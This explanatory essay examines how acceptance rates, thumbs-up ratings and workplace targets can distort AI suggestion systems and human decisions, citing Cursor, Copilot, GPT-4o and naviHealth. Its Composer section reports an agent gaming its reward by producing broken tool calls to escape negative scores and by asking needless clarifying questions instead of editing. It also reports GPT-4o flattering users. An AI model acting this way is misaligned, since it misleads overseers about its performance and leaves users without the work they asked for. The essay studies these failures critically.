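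Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten sets of existing data, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It was more accurate than showing people the model's advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points. The difference came from how each method settled disagreements between the first person and the model:

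| Final answer followed the model | Person sees the advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| When the model was right | 34% | 71% |
| When the model was wrong | 20% | 53% |

These figures give a d′ of about 0.4 for people who saw the advice and about 0.5 for the second person, so the two were about equally good at telling good advice from bad. The method did better mainly because it sided with the model far more often, and the model was right in 77% of all cases. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that accepting more advice would sometimes work as well. In Lai and Tan's fake-review data, the model was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate. On that task, some groups who saw the model's advice with explanations or with its accuracy rate did better than the new method.

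The new method also uses more human labour in this comparison, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that role to senior staff, who would then see only the difficult cases. But they calculated their results by pairing answers that people had already given alone. In a hospital, a senior doctor who saw only disputed cases would know that a colleague and the model had disagreed, and that might change her judgement.

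The method suits short answers that are easy to compare, such as a diagnosis or a decision on an insurance claim. It would make little sense for code completion, because a programmer would have to write every line before seeing the model's suggestion.

### From experiments to working products

None of these experiments took place in a deployed product. Most participants were members of the public who spent a short session on an unfamiliar task. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, a review presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that research on reliance has largely overlooked realistic decisions. Berger and colleagues used data that include decisions by dermatologists and endoscopists, but those doctors were also taking part in studies.

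Low stakes may make people look more careless than they would be at work. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that online workers looking for fake reviews used a model's advice more appropriately when they had more to lose, whether or not they saw an explanation. In the maze experiments, people also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But other conditions may make people look more careful than they would be at work, since most of these experiments had many more errors than a good product would and gave participants little time to get bored. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for every suggestion, month after month, may start doing something else during the wait.

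The closest evidence from deployed products comes from Zara and Penda Health. Their changes made managers and clinicians more willing to follow suggestions that were mostly good, but neither company measured whether users became better at rejecting bad ones.

A company could test an interface change by randomly assigning users to different versions and having experts check a sample of suggestions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance as large as the one in the meal experiment, from 64% to 48%, it would need about 150 wrong suggestions per version. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, the experts would have to check about 3,000 per version, and more if many come from the same few users.

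## What happens when acceptance becomes a target

Expert checks are slow and expensive, but a popular product can record acceptances at almost no cost. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs its completion model, Tab, more than 400 million times a day. A company with this much data may use acceptance to choose which suggestions to show, and then to train the model. Managers can also set targets for how often staff follow a model's suggestions. In each case, acceptance can rise while the suggestions, or the decisions people make with them, get worse.

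### Hiding suggestions that users would probably reject

The simplest use of acceptance is to filter suggestions. A small model estimates the chance that the user will accept a suggestion, and the software shows it only if that chance is above a threshold. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a filter that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. The Cursor team's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

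A filter like this can work without any information about the suggestion itself. The prediction model that Jiang and colleagues built has 12 inputs, which cover the developer's recent habits, the project's history and the version of the editor. None of them describes the suggestion or whether its code works. Used as a filter, the model would have hidden about 14% of the accepted suggestions in the test.

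Filtering also limits what the company can learn later. If a developer rejects nearly everything during a difficult week, the filter may show her fewer suggestions the next week, and the company can't tell whether she would have accepted the hidden ones. This is the selective labels problem again, and the company can reduce it by showing a small random share of the suggestions the filter would have hidden.

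### Cursor's 25% rule

Cursor wanted Tab itself to avoid producing suggestions that users would reject, so it trained the model with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries different actions, each action earns a number called a reward, and training makes the actions with high rewards more likely. Jackson and colleagues explain the idea with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept:

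expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore beats showing nothing only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection:

expected reward = (1 − t) × p − t × (1 − p) = p − t

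Choosing t means deciding how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion makes up for. The number is nine when t is 10%, three when it is 25%, and one when it is 50%. A company that thinks unwanted suggestions badly disrupt its users should set t high.

The 25% is the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion, so the overall acceptance rate will be higher. If half of the suggestions shown have a 30% chance of acceptance and half have a 70% chance, users will accept 50% of them. A model trained only to raise that rate would drop the 30% group, and eventually show only the suggestions most likely to be accepted. Cursor's rule doesn't encourage this, because each suggestion with a 30% chance still adds 0.05 to the expected reward.

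The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Training needs users' responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Each round takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300. The new one would show 790, and users would accept about 303 (38.4%). The number of acceptances hardly changes, but rejections fall from 700 to 487. Programmers benefit from 213 fewer unwanted interruptions, but that doesn't mean they got more useful code, and Cursor's post gives no figures for correctness.

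GitHub reports a similar pattern for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. The table compares each release with the version it replaced. The last column is the product of the two changes, assuming the number of opportunities stayed the same.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
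| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

Developers had complained about getting too many suggestions, and GitHub deliberately cut the number in May. The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but users probably accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before.

### How the rule can favour a wrong suggestion

Suppose a shop's program needs the average price of the items in a customer's basket, and should return 0 if the basket is empty. The model could suggest either of these lines:

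- `return sum(prices) / len(prices)`
- `return sum(prices) / len(prices) if prices else 0`

The shorter line divides by zero and crashes when the basket is empty, but it looks familiar, so 60% of programmers would accept it. The longer line is correct but takes more effort to read, so only 20% would accept it. With Cursor's simplified reward, the shorter line has an expected reward of 0.35 and the longer one −0.05. The model therefore learns to suggest the shorter line, and to show nothing rather than suggest the longer one.

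Programmers reject a lot of bad code, so training on acceptance will often improve a model. But it can also reward code with mistakes that are hard to notice at a glance. Giving the 0.75 reward only for accepted code that is also correct would solve this problem, but the software would have to check whether the code is correct when it assigns the reward.

### Short suggestions, then long comments

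GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. It therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, which measures how much suggested text users accept and keep after editing. GitHub says a newer model improved this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

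Counting characters instead of acceptances changes which suggestions look best. Suppose users accept a ten-character suggestion 60% of the time and a 200-character function 20% of the time, and keep what they accept. The short suggestion has the higher acceptance rate, but it adds an average of six characters each time it appears, while the function adds 40.

The new measure also has a weakness. If the model adds a 100-character comment to the function, and users accept the suggestion just as often and leave the comment in place, the average rises from 40 characters to 60, even though the program does nothing more than before. Comments are an easy way to add length because the computer ignores them, so they can't break the code.

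GitHub had a similar problem when an early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly and the model produced too many comments. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. It doesn't publish the reward it used, so the character count may not have caused the extra comments.

GitHub trains its next edit suggestions model with a reward from another model, which grades each suggestion for correctness and for how easy the change is to read. Its staff regularly examine the results and revise the grading criteria. This could help in cases like the empty basket, if the grader detects the mistake. But acceptance also influences which models reach users. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month and tests the most promising on live requests, where it tracks how often users accept or hide suggestions and how fast the suggestions arrive. Repeatedly choosing the candidate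 whose suggestions users accept most often would also favour mistakes that users tend to accept, even if acceptance was never part of the training reward.

### Training an agent on users' responses

Cursor has also applied the method to Composer, its programming agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and checks it against a set of tests. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Training on real users' responses avoids the need to simulate users, which is much harder than simulating computers.

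In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The first two gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Both measures also resemble the signals the model trains on, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check would be.

The training also produced two examples of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally removed any example with a broken tool call from the training data. Composer learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a removed example could never earn a negative reward. For instance, if success earned 1 and failure earned −1, a task with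 a 20% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the original reward never favored stopping. The share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

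This is much the same incentive as in the 25% rule, where showing nothing earns 0. It suits a completion tool, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. It suits an agent much less well, because a user who asks for a bug fix and gets a needless question back still has the bug and also has to answer the question.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

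The update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Like accepting a suggestion, giving a thumbs-up records how a person reacts to an answer before finding out whether it was any good. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

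OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the update without the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more generally that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

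User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and the automatic test results looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results. It released the update, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

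### Holding staff to a predicted length of stay

Targets can also push people towards a model's output. The best-known allegations concern naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for people on Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US public insurance programme for older people. UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, acquired naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses the experience of similar patients to estimate, among other things, how many days of rehabilitation someone will need in a nursing home.

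The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) describes an investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT. They reported that naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and later within 1%. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, another summary of the investigation, calls this an overall target and says that employees who didn't follow the predictions closely risked being fired. The *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit by patients and the estates of deceased patients makes similar allegations, based partly on STAT's reporting.

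A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgement. For a predicted stay of 20 days, it is less than five hours. If the target applies to the average, a case manager with 50 such patients has 1,000 predicted days and a margin of ten days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would put her over it unless she sent others home early. Under such a target, close agreement between predicted and actual stays is very weak evidence that the predictions were right. If the company later trained the software on those stays, its old predictions would have influenced the data that seemed to support the new ones.

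UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that naviHealth uses nH Predict to refuse coverage. It says that only doctors can refuse coverage, after reviewing each case and without relying on the software. The roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve coverage but not refuse it. They use nH Predict to plan for a patient's return home and to help choose when to review her case.

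Those dates could matter, though, because on a review date the coordinator either approves a longer stay or passes the case to a doctor. If she is under pressure to match the prediction, she may pass the case on sooner, and the doctor could then end the stay without ever looking at nH Predict.

The court has not ruled on these facts. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs go ahead with their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which say clinical staff and doctors will make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 onward. These could show whether the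 target existed and what happened to staff who missed it.

The order also cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at once, the increase alone can't show whether the algorithm, a target or some other change in management was responsible.

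In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September extended one deadline and required both sides to propose changes to the others, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

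### Workplace targets for AI use

Some employers set broader targets for working with AI. The software company that He and colleagues studied aimed to double merged pull requests per engineer, and human review became less common as output rose. That target was at least based on finished work. A target for using AI is easier to meet without accomplishing anything. For example, someone who asks one question a week counts as a habitual user on Microsoft's scale.

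A target for the acceptance rate is easy to meet. A programmer who needs five more acceptances can accept five suggestions and then delete them. Measuring how much accepted text remains later would expose this, but it would also give her a reason to keep mediocre code.

Even if everyone responds honestly, the same target can help one person and harm another. Ana and Ben, who checked insurance claims, each accepted 80 of the model's 100 suggestions. Suppose their manager now requires 90. Each has to accept ten of the 20 suggestions they would have rejected, and they choose those ten at random:

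| | Right suggestions among the 20 rejected | Correct decisions before the target | Expected correct decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 84 | 82 |
| Ben | 16 | 68 | 74 |

Ben improves because most of his rejections were mistakes, but Ana gets worse because most of hers were right. The manager can't see this because Ben and Ana still have identical acceptance rates. Penda Health also compared its clinicians by the alerts they left unresolved, but it had checked that the alerts were generally sound.

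### Failures that users don't report

Cursor argues that real users will expose reward hacking. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. People trying to get work done are less forgiving, so Jackson and colleagues argue that each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but it is disputed whether the reward does capture this.

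The GPT-4o update gives this argument some support. The smaller group who tried the model before its full release had seemed to like it, but within two days of that release, early usage, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. One flattering answer can be pleasant, and the fault is easier to see across thousands of conversations. Similarly, each of Composer's questions might have looked reasonable to the person who got it, and Cursor found the problem by watching the overall rate of edits.

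Users are good at reporting failures they notice straight away, such as a program that won't run, but they can't report a fault that hasn't appeared yet. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas the undefined variable that Devin added to one project went unfixed for 42 days. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often as agents take on longer tasks, but to give more informative feedback because they will be judging a complete result. However, a complete result can still contain a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

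People also can't report an error they don't know enough to recognise, or a good suggestion that a filter hid from them. Sometimes the person harmed isn't the user. If a case manager follows a prediction and a patient leaves the nursing home too soon, the software records the case manager's agreement but gives the patient no way to report the harm.

OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model over concerns about its behaviour, even when trial users like the model.
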